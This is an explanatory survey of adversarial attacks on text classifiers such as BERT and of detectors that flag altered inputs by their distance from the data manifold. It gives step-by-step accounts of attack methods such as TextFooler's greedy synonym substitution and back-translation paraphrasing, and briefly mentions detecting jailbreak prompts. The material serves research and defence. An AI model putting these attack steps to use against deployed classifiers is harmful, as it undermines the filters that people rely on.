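# Adversarial text as out-of-distribution data, and its detection with ensembles of representations

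## How text classifiers are attacked, and what it means to lie off the data manifold

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts under labels such as "positive review" and "negative review". An adversarial text is one that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gives it the wrong label, although a human reader would still give it the right one. Researchers first studied such inputs in image recognition, where changes too small for people to notice can alter how a classifier labels a photograph. In the later 2010s, they began to build similar attacks on classifiers of film reviews, news stories and other texts. The weakness matters wherever people rely on a classifier to filter spam, spot fake news or tally opinions without reading the texts themselves.

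One response is to train a classifier that resists the attacks. Another is to leave the classifier alone and put a detector in front of it, which flags suspicious inputs so that the operator can discard them but doesn't try to correct their labels. Many detectors rely on a geometric idea. A modern classifier turns each text into a list of numbers, or a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and ordinary texts may occupy only a thin part of that space. If adversarial texts fall outside that part, we should be able to detect them by measuring distances. *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples Based on Distributional Characteristics of Data Representations* (Liu, Dras and Zhang, 2022) presents MDRE, a detector based on this idea that combines distances measured in four language models. Experiments are needed to test whether adversarial texts do fall outside, and which region they fall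 outside.

### From a text to a label

In most of these experiments, the victim model (the classifier the attacker is trying to fool) is a version of BERT, a language model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google introduced in *BERT* (2018). During pre-training, the model learns to fill in words hidden in books and Wikipedia articles. For fine-tuning, researchers add one output layer and then train the whole network on labelled examples, such as film reviews marked positive or negative.

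A review then passes through the base version of the model as follows. A tokenizer cuts it into pieces from a vocabulary of 30,000; common words stay whole, while rare words and misspellings break into fragments. It also puts a special classification marker at the front. Each piece becomes a vector, a list of 768 numbers that encodes the piece and its position. Twelve layers rewrite these vectors one after the other, and in every layer each position draws on all the others, so a change to any word in the review can also alter the vector at the front marker. After the twelfth layer that front vector goes to the output layer, which computes one score per label and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. With scores *a* for positive and *b* for negative,

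p(positive) = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*)).

Scores of 2 and −1 give probabilities of about 0.95 and 0.05. The classifier outputs the label with the higher probability, and that probability is its confidence. The decision boundary is the set of points where the two most probable labels are equally probable.

The vector that encodes a text at a given layer is its representation, or embedding. A text has a representation at every layer, and one of Liu and colleagues' detectors uses the front marker's vector from all twelve. Representations also depend on training. Devlin and colleagues caution that before fine-tuning, the front marker's final-layer vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence. So we can say where a text lies only for a particular layer of a particular model.

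### One review sentence under attack

*Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022) formally defines a successful adversarial example. Let F be the victim model and F* an oracle that always returns the correct label. A text x′ is a successful adversarial example of x if F*(x) = F(x) ≠ F(x′) and x′ satisfies a list of constraints on how much it may differ from x. The formula does not require x′ to have the same correct label as x, so the definition relies on the constraints to ensure this, which they do imperfectly.

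Liu and colleagues illustrate the attacks with a sentence of praise. The table shows only its opening clause and final adjective. The words between them are "but together they are", or a garbled or contracted version.

| Version | Opening clause | Final adjective | Classifier's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | This is a story of two misfits who don't stand a chance alone | magnificent | Positive |
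| Character-level | TZyTis is a sotry of two misifts who don't stad a ccange alUone | mgnificent | Negative |
| Word-level | This is a conte of two who don't stands a opportunities alone | opulent | Negative |
| Phrase-level | Why don't you have two misfits who don't stand a chance alone | beautiful | Negative |

Character-level attacks swap, drop or add letters, or imitate typos by replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. A single well-chosen character edit per text cut the accuracy of a BERT sentiment classifier from 90.3% to 45.8% in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019). Liu and colleagues edit randomly chosen words and allow up to 256 edits in a long review, which makes the text much messier.

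The word-level row comes from a 2018 attack by Moustafa Alzantot and colleagues. The attack uses a genetic algorithm to cross and mutate a population of rewordings, and a language model to screen out substitutes that do not fit the context.

A paraphrasing network produced the phrase-level row, but for their experiments Liu and colleagues used back-translation, the method Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin described in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models* (2018). Ribeiro and colleagues' program translates an English sentence into other languages (French and Portuguese in their own tests) and back again to produce a set of paraphrases. It scores each paraphrase by dividing the probability that the round trip produces it by the probability that the round trip returns the original sentence unchanged, with a cap at 1. Then it submits the paraphrases to the classifier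 until one changes the label or the score drops below a threshold. Replacing "movie" with "film" in "Yeah, the movie pretty much sucked" changed a small sentiment classifier's prediction from negative to positive, and the same swap flipped 2% of its previously correct predictions.

### TextFooler and its relatives

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, the attack that appears most often in the detection literature. The attacker only needs to submit texts to the victim model and read the probabilities it returns. The search is greedy, so it takes the best available replacement at each word and never revisits earlier choices.

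1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the probability of the correct label falls. The fall is the word's importance. If "positive" drops from 0.96 to 0.60 when "magnificent" disappears, the importance of "magnificent" is 0.36. (Where the deletion alone changes the label, the rise in the new label's probability is added on top.)
2. Rank the words by importance and discard function words such as "the" and "when".
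3. For the top word, fetch up to 50 near-synonyms from a set of word vectors that other researchers had tuned to bring synonyms together. Their cosine similarity to the original word must exceed 0.7, on a scale where 1 means the same direction.
4. Keep the candidates with the same part of speech.
5. Insert each candidate into the sentence, compare the new sentence with the old one by means of a separate sentence encoder, and drop the candidates that fall below a similarity threshold.
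6. Submit the survivors to the victim model. If any of them changes the label, pick the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the original, return that text and stop.
7. If none does, keep the candidate that lowers the correct label's probability most, and repeat from step 3 with the next word. If the words run out, the attack has failed.

On short film reviews of about 20 words, this cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing one word in six. On full-length reviews from the film site IMDB, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6% with only 6.1% of the words changed. Much of the drop depends on the ranking. When Jin and colleagues changed the same number of words but picked them at random, accuracy on the short reviews fell only to 68.3%.

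In step 6, the search stops at the first label change. Among the candidates that change the label, it picks the text most similar to the original, however low the victim model's confidence in the wrong label. The result tends to lie just over the decision boundary, but it can lie further away because a single word can change the probabilities a lot. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) includes examples in which the victim's confidence in the wrong label is 69% and 75% for two film reviews, and 87% and 34% for two news items. A confidence of 34% can be the highest because the news classifier has four labels. Some later experimenters continue the search until the victim model has high confidence in the wrong label, which produces far-boundary examples.

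Ren and colleagues' own attack, PWWS, replaces words with synonyms from the dictionary WordNet. It orders the replacements by how much each one changes the probability, weighted by the importance of the original word, and also stops when the label changes. BAE (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) hides a word and uses BERT to predict words that could fill the gap; it can also insert new words. BERT-Attack (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) also uses BERT's predictions but leaves the original word visible, so that the predictions stay closer to its meaning. TF-adj, from *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), is TextFooler's search under stricter constraints: a similarity of at least 0.9 between words and 0.98 between sentences, plus a grammar checker.

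Morris and colleagues introduced TF-adj because human judges were, on average, unsure whether TextFooler's edits preserved meaning. With tighter constraints, the judges mostly agreed that the meaning was preserved, but the attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. A fair share of the text attacks counted as successful therefore depend on lenient constraints, and the edits may have changed the correct label of some "adversarial examples" in the experiments.

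The standard tests have changed little since then. Yoo and colleagues built their 2022 benchmark from TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and TF-adj, and in *RTD-Guard* Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) still name the first three as typical of the attacks their detector must withstand.

### Words and pixels

Most attackers of text classifiers search through actual words and watch how the classifier responds, because text can't be changed by tiny amounts the way an image can. An attacker of an image classifier can compute the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the pixels raise the classifier's error fastest, and take a small step that way. But there is no word halfway between "film" and "movie". One can compute a gradient for the word vectors, but, as Ren and colleagues point out, it is hard to map the shifted vector back to a real word. Changes to text are also always detectable in principle.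 Two images can look identical to a person while differing in every pixel, but Morris and colleagues observe that two different texts are never entirely indistinguishable, which is why every attack needs constraints on meaning and grammar.

An image attacker who knows the model can aim directly at a point in representation space, but an attacker using TextFooler chooses words, and the victim model's layers determine where the representation moves. Each piece of the input may look normal on its own, since even a misspelling is split into fragments from the ordinary vocabulary, each with its usual vector. Anything unusual about the text must then be in the combination of pieces, and it must survive the encoding. For this reason, Liu and colleagues worried that distances in any one model might be a weak signal, so they combined several models.

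### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a classifier stores each review as two numbers, x and y. The positive training reviews lie along a segment at y = 1, from x = 0 to x = 10, and the negative ones lie along a parallel segment at y = −1. New ordinary reviews fall within 0.15 of their class's segment. Together, the two segments form the data manifold, a surface that ordinary data lie near and that has fewer dimensions than the space around it (here, lines in a plane). Each segment is a class submanifold, the part of the manifold that one class occupies. The decision boundary is at y = 0.8, so the classifier labels reviews above that height positive and those below it negative.

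| Point | Classifier's label | Distance to the nearest segment | Distance to the segment of that label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (4, 1.1) | Positive | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B (4, 0.7) | Negative | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| C (4, −0.95) | Negative | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| D (4, −5) | Negative | 4 | 4 |

A is an ordinary positive review. An attacker can change the predicted label by moving a positive review down from (4, 1) to B, a distance of 0.3. B is still near the positive training reviews and far from the negative ones the classifier groups it with. If the attacker moved the review all the way across to C, it would still be mislabeled, but its position would be normal. D is far from all the training data.

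An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is improbable under the distribution that produced the training data. Inputs far from the manifold are usually improbable, but an input on the manifold can be OOD too. For example, the point (14, −1) lies on the line of the negative segment, four units past its end. If we take the manifold to continue along that line, the point is on the manifold but still OOD, because no training reviews come from there.

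The off-manifold premise is the claim that adversarial examples lie away from the data manifold, or away from the submanifold of the class the model assigns them to. Liu and colleagues assume that texts with the same predicted label share a submanifold. In their account, an attack moves a text from one submanifold to another, where it becomes an outlier. They therefore expect an adversarial text to be farther than a normal text from its nearest training example with the same predicted label. B in the table illustrates this case. The premise needs evidence because a change of label doesn't guarantee the larger distance. C's label has also changed, but C is not an outlier.

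### Three claims that run together

Calling an adversarial text out-of-distribution can mean that it is unusual as language, that its representation is far from all training data, or that its representation is far from the class the model assigned. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another.

One can measure how unusual a text's wording is without the victim model, for example by perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts each next word. Attacks differ widely in how unusual their wording is. Garg and Ramakrishnan give two rewordings of "This film offers many delights and surprises", both of which a BERT classifier labelled negative. TextFooler produced "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises", which no reviewer would write. BAE produced "This movie offers enough delights and surprises", which is ordinary English, so odd wording cannot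 be the whole explanation for adversarial examples.

A representation that is far from all training data, like D, is also far from its assigned class, because that class is part of the training data. B is far from its assigned class too, but its nearest neighbours are close by and belong to the other class. A detector that pools the training data of all classes could therefore miss B, while one that compares it only with examples of the predicted label would flag it.

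An ordinary text can also lie far from its assigned class because the classifier got it wrong. A positive review that the model calls negative may well lie nearer to the positive examples, so a detector that relies on this distance may partly be catching classification errors. How much this inflates or depresses the detector's score depends on whether the experimenters put misclassified ordinary texts into the normal test set. Yoo and colleagues include them, while Liu and colleagues keep only the normal texts that the victim model classifies correctly.

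### How to score a detector

Most detectors compute a suspicion score for each text and flag the text if its score exceeds a threshold. For example, at a given threshold, a detector might flag 800 of 1,000 adversarial texts and 100 of 1,000 normal texts.

The true positive rate, the share of adversarial texts that the detector catches, is 800/1,000, or 80%. The false positive rate, the share of normal texts that it wrongly flags, is 100/1,000, or 10%. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a true positive rate is hard to interpret without the matching false positive rate. Researchers therefore often fix the false positive rate (Yoo and colleagues choose 10%) and report the true positive rate at that level.

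F1 combines the true positive rate with precision, the share of flagged texts that really are adversarial. Precision here is 800/900, or 89%, and F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.84. Unlike the two rates, F1 depends on the mix of texts. With 10 adversarial texts among the 1,000 normal ones and the same detector, 8 true alarms drown among 100 false ones, precision drops to 7% and F1 to 0.14. (Yoo and colleagues' sentence defining the true positive rate in fact describes precision, but their numbers fit the usual meaning. By this reference's own arithmetic, a true positive rate of 96.6% at 10% false positives gives an F1 of 93.5% on equal numbers of texts, which is the figure they print.)

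AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It equals the probability that a random adversarial text gets a higher suspicion score than a random normal one. The 2,000 texts form a million such pairs, so an AUROC of 0.9 means that the adversarial text scores higher in 900,000 of them. Random scoring would give about 0.5. The detector with 80% true positives and 10% false positives at one threshold could have an AUROC anywhere from 0.72 to 0.98, depending on how it ranks the texts above and below that threshold. Which of two detectors is better can therefore depend on the metric.

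Yoo and colleagues tested two suspicion scores on IMDB reviews that TF-adj had altered to fool BERT. Perplexity under the language model GPT-2 reached an AUROC of 0.679. A score for how improbable the text's last-layer representation was, given the distribution they had fitted to each class, reached 0.987. The wording was only mildly odd, while the representations stood out sharply, so one of the three claims can hold much more strongly than another. These results don't show whether the texts were far from all the training data, like D, or between two classes, like B. A search that stops at the first label change would tend to leave them between classes.

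## Image classifiers, where the off-manifold idea began

Researchers first proposed that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold to explain why small, deliberately chosen changes to an image fool a network when larger random changes often don't. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to an image's pixels that would make a network give a wrong label. They succeeded with every image they tried, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, the network still classified 51% of images correctly after random noise had made the digits hardly readable, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

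Every image had misclassified images close to it, yet the networks rarely made errors on ordinary test images. To explain this, Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial images occupy "pockets" of extremely low probability, spread densely through the space of images. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers, which lie as close as you like to any real number, even though a real number picked at random is practically never rational. The errors also carried over from one network to another. A network trained on one half of MNIST misclassified 5.9% of digits altered to fool a network trained on the other half, and 43% when the researchers enlarged the changes. With random noise of the same sizes, the error rates were 2.4% and 2.7%.

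### The tilted boundary

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued instead that networks behave too much like linear functions, in which many tiny changes, one per pixel, add up to a large change in the score. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the score also grows with the number of pixels, so the change does not grow relative to the score. When they enlarged the digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, the changes needed to fool a linear classifier were as visible as before. They also found the pocket idea incomplete because it does not explain why training would create pockets.

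Their own explanation starts from the fact that ordinary images fill only a thin part of the space. Training fixes where the decision boundary crosses that part, but the boundary also extends beyond it, and there it can run at almost any angle. Suppose the data have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and *s* = 0.001 in another, and that the boundary passes through their centre. If we tilt the boundary towards the thin direction, from an angle θ₁ to an angle θ₂, the share of normally distributed data that changes label is

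(1/π) × [arctan(*s* tan θ₂) − arctan(*s* tan θ₁)].

For a tilt from 9 to 81 degrees this comes to 0.2%, so the difference would hardly show on a test set. But by this reference's calculation, the distance to the boundary from a point one standard deviation out falls from 0.99 to 0.16. The shortest path across the boundary now runs almost entirely in the thin direction and ends more than 150 standard deviations from ordinary data. An adversarial change can therefore be tiny in pixels but very large relative to the spread of the data, which is what a distance-based detector needs. Tanay and Griffin proved this only for linear classifiers, so extending it to deep networks is an analogy.

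### Testing batches of inputs

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, tested whether adversarial inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. They measured the gap between two sets of inputs by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is the largest difference between the sets in the average value of any function from a given family. For most attacks, between 10 and 100 adversarial inputs were enough for the test to reject a common distribution in all 200 repetitions. For an attack on decision trees that alters about one pixel per digit, even 500 inputs were too few.

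They also argued that the distributions must differ, because otherwise the classifier would label the adversarial inputs correctly. But the same argument applies to any set of ordinary images that the classifier gets wrong, so it proves less than it seems to. Changes other than attacks also shift the distribution. The MMD between two sets of unaltered digits was 0.105, and the strongest attack raised it to 0.603, blurring to 1.021 and subsampling to 2.159.

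When Grosse and colleagues compared the inputs with one class at a time, the results were hard to interpret because their text and table conflict. They write that the test was more sensitive with the class that the classifier had wrongly assigned, as one would expect if adversarial inputs are outliers there. In their table, however, the comparison with the original class never needs more inputs and sometimes needs far fewer. The test also can't identify which inputs in a batch are adversarial, which would require a score for each input.

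### Kernel density and dropout uncertainty

In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) based their detection method on the assumption that adversarial images never lie on the data manifold. They argued that a meaningless change to the pixels, one that doesn't change the true label, must push the image off the manifold. Because such an image may still be close to the submanifold of its assigned class, they used two scores.

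The first estimates how densely the training data of the assigned class surround the image. Let φ(x) be the representation of image x in the last hidden layer. The kernel density is

K(x) = Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²),

where the sum runs over the training images xᵢ whose label is the one the network predicts for x. The bandwidth σ sets how fast a training image's contribution fades with distance. With σ = 1, an image at distance 1 contributes 0.37 and one at distance 3 contributes 0.0001. In the two-dimensional example of the previous section, point B would get a low density, because it is far from the negative reviews, and point C would pass as normal.

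The second score doesn't use distance. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random part of a network's units at each step. Feinman and colleagues kept it running after training, classified each image 50 times with different units switched off, and computed the variance of the outputs:

U(x) = (1/T) Σ ŷₜᵀŷₜ − ȳᵀȳ,

where ŷₜ is the vector of class probabilities in run t, ȳ is the average of these vectors and T = 50. (They divide by the number of classes, which doesn't affect the ranking.) If the probability of one class keeps jumping between 0.9 and 0.1, its variance is 0.16; if it stays between 0.96 and 0.94, the variance is at most 0.0001. High variance suggests that the image lies close to a decision boundary.

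Feinman and colleagues combined the two scores with a logistic regression and tested it on images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and SVHN (photographed house numbers). They attacked only images that the network had classified correctly. They also counted images with random noise of the same size as the adversarial changes as normal, so the detector couldn't succeed just by detecting noise. The AUROC was 0.926 on MNIST, 0.855 on CIFAR-10 and 0.902 on SVHN. They had trained the regression on adversarial images from the same attack methods, so these figures are for familiar attacks.

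The two scores differed in which adversarial images they detected. One attack, the basic iterative method (BIM), takes many small steps along the gradient. On CIFAR-10, when the search stopped at the first wrong label, the variance was higher than for the original image in 83.4% of cases and the density was lower in 76.4%. When the search continued well past the boundary, producing an early kind of far-boundary example, the variance was higher in only 4.0% of cases, but the density was lower in 98.8%. The network now predicted the wrong class with little uncertainty, but the images still did not lie among that class's training images. This is good evidence for the off-manifold premise, at least for this attack and this layer.

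### Local intrinsic dimensionality

A density depends on how many neighbours a point has and how close they are. In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) instead used local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which depends on the pattern of the distances to those neighbours. Their example has two points with the same number of neighbours, average distance to them and kernel density, but very different arrangements of neighbours. The LID is 1.53 for one point and 4.36 for the other.

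Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how fast the number of data points within distance r of a point grows with r. If the data fill a line, doubling r doubles the count. On a plane the count grows fourfold, and in *m* dimensions it grows by a factor of 2 to the power *m*. LID is the *m* that matches the growth around the point. If F(r) is the share of the data within distance r, the LID at distance r is r F′(r) / F(r), and the LID of the point is the limit as r shrinks to zero.

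In practice one has only a few neighbours and must estimate *m* from them. Ma and colleagues adopt an existing maximum likelihood estimator without deriving it, but the derivation is short. Suppose that *k* neighbours lie within a radius *w* and that growth follows the power law exactly, so F(r) = (r/w)^m within that radius. A neighbour at distance r then has probability density m r^(m−1) / w^m. Taking logarithms and adding up over the *k* neighbours gives the log-likelihood

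k ln m + m Σ ln(rᵢ/w) − Σ ln rᵢ.

Its slope with respect to *m* is k/m + Σ ln(rᵢ/w). This is zero at the maximum, so m = −k / Σ ln(rᵢ/w). If we use the distance of the furthest neighbour, r_k, as the radius, we get the formula that Ma and colleagues use:

LID(x) = −[ (1/k) Σ ln(rᵢ/r_k) ]⁻¹.

Here it is for two sets of four distances.

| Distances to the four neighbours | ln(rᵢ/r₄) | Mean | Estimated LID |
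|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | −1.386, −0.693, −0.288, 0 | −0.592 | 1.7 |
| 3, 3.5, 3.8, 4 | −0.288, −0.134, −0.051, 0 | −0.118 | 8.5 |

Neighbours along a line should be evenly spaced, and the true value there is 1. Four neighbours are too few for an accurate estimate, but 20 evenly spaced ones give 1.1. In the second row, no neighbours are close by, and all of them are at nearly the same distance.

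Ma and colleagues take a high LID estimate as a sign of an adversarial example. An attacker can alter every pixel, so the altered image can leave the low-dimensional surface in a great many directions, and its neighbours probably come from several submanifolds. But a high estimate doesn't require a high-dimensional neighbourhood. If x lies on a line with four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the estimate is 1.7. Moving x five units away from the line at a right angle changes the distances to 5.1, 5.4, 5.8 and 6.4 and raises the estimate to 8.1, although the neighbours still lie on one line. A high estimate may simply mean that a point stands apart from its neighbours, which could also be true of an unusual image that nobody has altered.

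The detector computes LID at every layer of the network, using the 20 or 30 nearest neighbours in a random batch of 100 normal training images, and feeds all the values to a logistic regression. The neighbours can come from any class, whereas kernel density uses only images from the class the network assigned. Against an attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, which searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier, LID reached an AUROC of 0.989 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.938 for kernel density and dropout variance combined. LID was weaker against an attack that takes a single large step along the gradient, at 0.824, but still better than kernel density alone, at 0.649.

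Ma and colleagues also trained detectors on that one-step attack and tested them on others. LID still scored 0.933 against Carlini and Wagner's attack. Dropout variance scored 0.027 on far-boundary BIM examples, far below chance, because the detector had learned to flag high variance and these images had less variance than normal ones. However, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, found LID ineffective when the attacker had crafted the images on a different network. Liu and colleagues later adapted LID to the layers of BERT.

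### Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, dispensed with neighbours and summarised each class by a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. At a given layer, they compute the mean representation μ_c of each class c and a single covariance matrix Σ for all classes, which records how widely representations spread around their class mean in each direction. An image's suspicion score is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

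D(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c),

where f(x) is the representation. The inverse of Σ makes a step count for more in directions where ordinary data vary little.

The two-dimensional example shows why this helps. Suppose the positive reviews spread evenly along their segment and up to 0.15 to either side of it. Their mean is (5, 1), and their variances are 8.33 along the segment and 0.0075 across it. The normal review A and the adversarial review B are almost equally far from that mean in ordinary distance, at 1.00 and 1.04, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 1.5 and 12.1. The score uses the nearest class, which for B is the positive one, even though the classifier assigns B to the negative class. B's squared distance from the negative class would be 385.

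Lee and colleagues justify modelling representations as Gaussian by noting that Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to exactly the probabilities that a softmax output layer computes. A softmax layer doesn't guarantee Gaussian classes, though, so they checked the assumption by assigning each test image to the nearest class in Mahalanobis distance. This was about as accurate as the network itself.

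They refined the method by nudging the input slightly towards its nearest class before measuring, which separated normal from abnormal inputs more clearly in their experiments. They also add up the scores from several layers, using weights that a logistic regression learns from examples. The following table gives their AUROCs for CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet, a common type of deep image classifier. FGSM is the one-step gradient attack, and DeepFool, like Carlini and Wagner's attack, looks for a minimal change. The kernel density detector here includes the network's confidence instead of dropout variance.

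| Attack | Kernel density and confidence | LID | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.812 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| BIM | 0.823 | 0.963 | 0.996 |
| DeepFool | 0.811 | 0.885 | 0.916 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.559 | 0.822 | 0.958 |

LID scores lowest on the two attacks that make the smallest changes. Scores from different papers should be compared with caution. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack on CIFAR-10, LID scored 0.989 in Ma and colleagues' experiment and 0.822 in the one tabulated here, which used a different victim model. When Lee and colleagues trained their own detector on FGSM alone, it still reached 0.939 against Carlini and Wagner's attack, but only 0.781 against DeepFool.

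They separated the effects of the refinements only for unaltered inputs, using images of house numbers shown to a network trained on CIFAR-10. The last layer alone gave an AUROC of 0.939. Adding the other layers clearly helped, raising it to 0.984, but slightly perturbing the input while using only the last layer helped about as much, raising it to 0.983. Doing both gave 0.991.

*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) still treats Mahalanobis distance as a standard way to detect adversarial examples, and applies it to prompts designed to get round a language model's safeguards. After detectors of this family appeared, attackers who knew about them learned to evade them. Meanwhile, other researchers had begun to doubt that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold.

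### Errors on the manifold

Nobody knows exactly where the manifold of photographs is, so it's hard to prove that an adversarial example lies on it. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) therefore uses synthetic data with a known manifold. The points lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must tell which sphere a point is on. A network trained on 50 million points made no errors when tested on another 20 million.

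Then they attacked it, rescaling the point after every gradient step so that it returned to its sphere. This kept the point on the manifold and preserved its correct label, but they still found errors. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error was 0.18, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. These adversarial examples are on the manifold by construction, and all points on a sphere are equally probable, so a detector that looks for improbable positions cannot distinguish them from other points.

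Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit for any classifier of these spheres. If its accuracy on the inner sphere is *p* and there are *n* dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most on the order of Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions, this is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10, while two random points are typically 1.41 apart. The distance is small because most of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator. Even if all the errors are in a single cap around a pole, a cap that holds 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator, so it is close to most other points. They conclude that adversarial examples on such data are just the errors nearest to some correctly classified point, and that we can't expect to find signs of tampering in them.

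Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that it is doubtful how far this result extends beyond spheres. On MNIST, their network had an error rate of 0.7% and an average distance to the nearest error of 1.3. They could construct a set that contained 1% of the digits, with an average distance of 6.59 from a digit to the set, so the geometry of the digits doesn't force errors to be as close as they are. Even on the spheres, their attack found no errors in fewer than 100 dimensions. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a different learning method that classifies the spheres almost perfectly, including under attack.

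Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, used data closer to real images. They wrote a program that draws letters from 1,000 fonts and shifts, shears, scales and rotates them, so the manifold consists of every image the program can draw. They attacked a classifier of these letters in the usual way, by changing pixels, and then searched for the point on the manifold nearest to each adversarial image, keeping the font and letter fixed. It was almost always the original image, which means the attack had moved the image off the manifold at nearly a right angle. They found the same with real handwritten characters, using a rough local approximation of the manifold made from 50 neighbours.

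They then searched for errors on the manifold, by altering the program's settings instead of the pixels. For real images they used a neural network that had learned to generate examples of each class. They found adversarial examples this way too, but these were considerably harder to find and usually required larger changes to the image. The changes removed features such as the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover, whereas pixel-by-pixel adversarial changes resemble random noise. Stutz and colleagues regard the on-manifold examples as ordinary generalisation errors, because more training data makes a classifier more robust to them but not to pixel-by-pixel changes.

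### Real patterns that people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) raised a different challenge in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They attribute adversarial examples to "non-robust features", patterns in the data that predict the label well but that a small change can destroy or reverse. The classifier has learned real patterns that people don't see. In one experiment, they altered images until a network gave them another label, stored them under that wrong label, and trained a new network on them. The training set would look mislabelled to a person, but the new network could classify ordinary images, so the alterations must have carried real information about the wrong class.

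This matters for detection because an image that gains real features of the wrong class could also move towards that class in the network's representations, which would make distance a weaker sign of an attack. The image may still be off the manifold, though, because the visible shape of a dog and the faint patterns of a cat may never occur together naturally.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in general, arguing that if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) divides adversarial examples into those that exploit non-robust features and "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one set of weights. If that division is right, no single account of where adversarial examples lie will fit them all.

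### The defence of the premise

Defenders of the off-manifold premise can accept that errors exist on the manifold, because a detector needs to catch the examples that attackers actually produce. Stutz and colleagues' measurements suggest that a search over pixels leaves the manifold because errors are easiest to reach that way. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) answers Gilmer and colleagues more directly. If a model is built to respect the relevant symmetries of its data, such as rotation for the spheres, it makes no errors where data are dense, and any adversarial examples must lie where data are sparse. On this view, the errors on the spheres come from an imperfect learner. This reply is fair in theory, but the classifiers people use are also imperfect, so it doesn't rule out on-manifold errors in practice.

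Adi Shamir and colleagues tried to explain why off-manifold inputs fool trained networks so easily. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021), they propose that training has two phases. The decision boundary first moves close to the whole manifold, regardless of the images' classes. It then forms shallow dimples that bend it to the correct side of each training example. To illustrate this, they trained a network on red and blue points arranged like a chessboard on a sheet in three-dimensional space, and mapped the boundary's height above and below the sheet. In this model, the boundary lies just above or below every image, so a short step at a right angle to the manifold is enough to change the label, while reaching the other class along the manifold requires moving much farther.

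The dimpled boundary and Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary lead to the same expectation for detectors, but possibly only for classifiers with ordinary training. Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training set, may change the geometry. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that it removes the tilt, and reports that adversarial images then lie closer to the manifold. A classifier trained this way would be harder to fool, but the examples that still fool it would also be harder to detect by their distance from the manifold.

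Attackers of text can't take the short step at a right angle to the manifold, because they can't make such tiny changes. Swapping whole words is more like removing the tail of an 8, and a fluent swap, such as BAE's rewording of a film review, may be the text equivalent of an error on the manifold.

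## A text detector built on distances in four language models

In 2022, most detectors for adversarial text replaced words and measured how the classifier's output changed. Liu and colleagues wanted a detector that needs only representations, like those for images. They start from the off-manifold premise that an attack moves a text onto another class's submanifold, where it is an outlier. Specifically, they predict that the altered text is farther from its nearest training example with the new label than the original text was from its nearest training example with the old label.

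This prediction compares an altered text with its original, but a detector never has the original. Suppose ordinary reviews lie between 2 and 6 units from their nearest neighbour and every attack adds 1 unit to that distance. The prediction then holds for every pair, but a review at distance 4 could be an ordinary review or an altered one that started at 3. Detection works well only if the shift is large compared with the ordinary spread.

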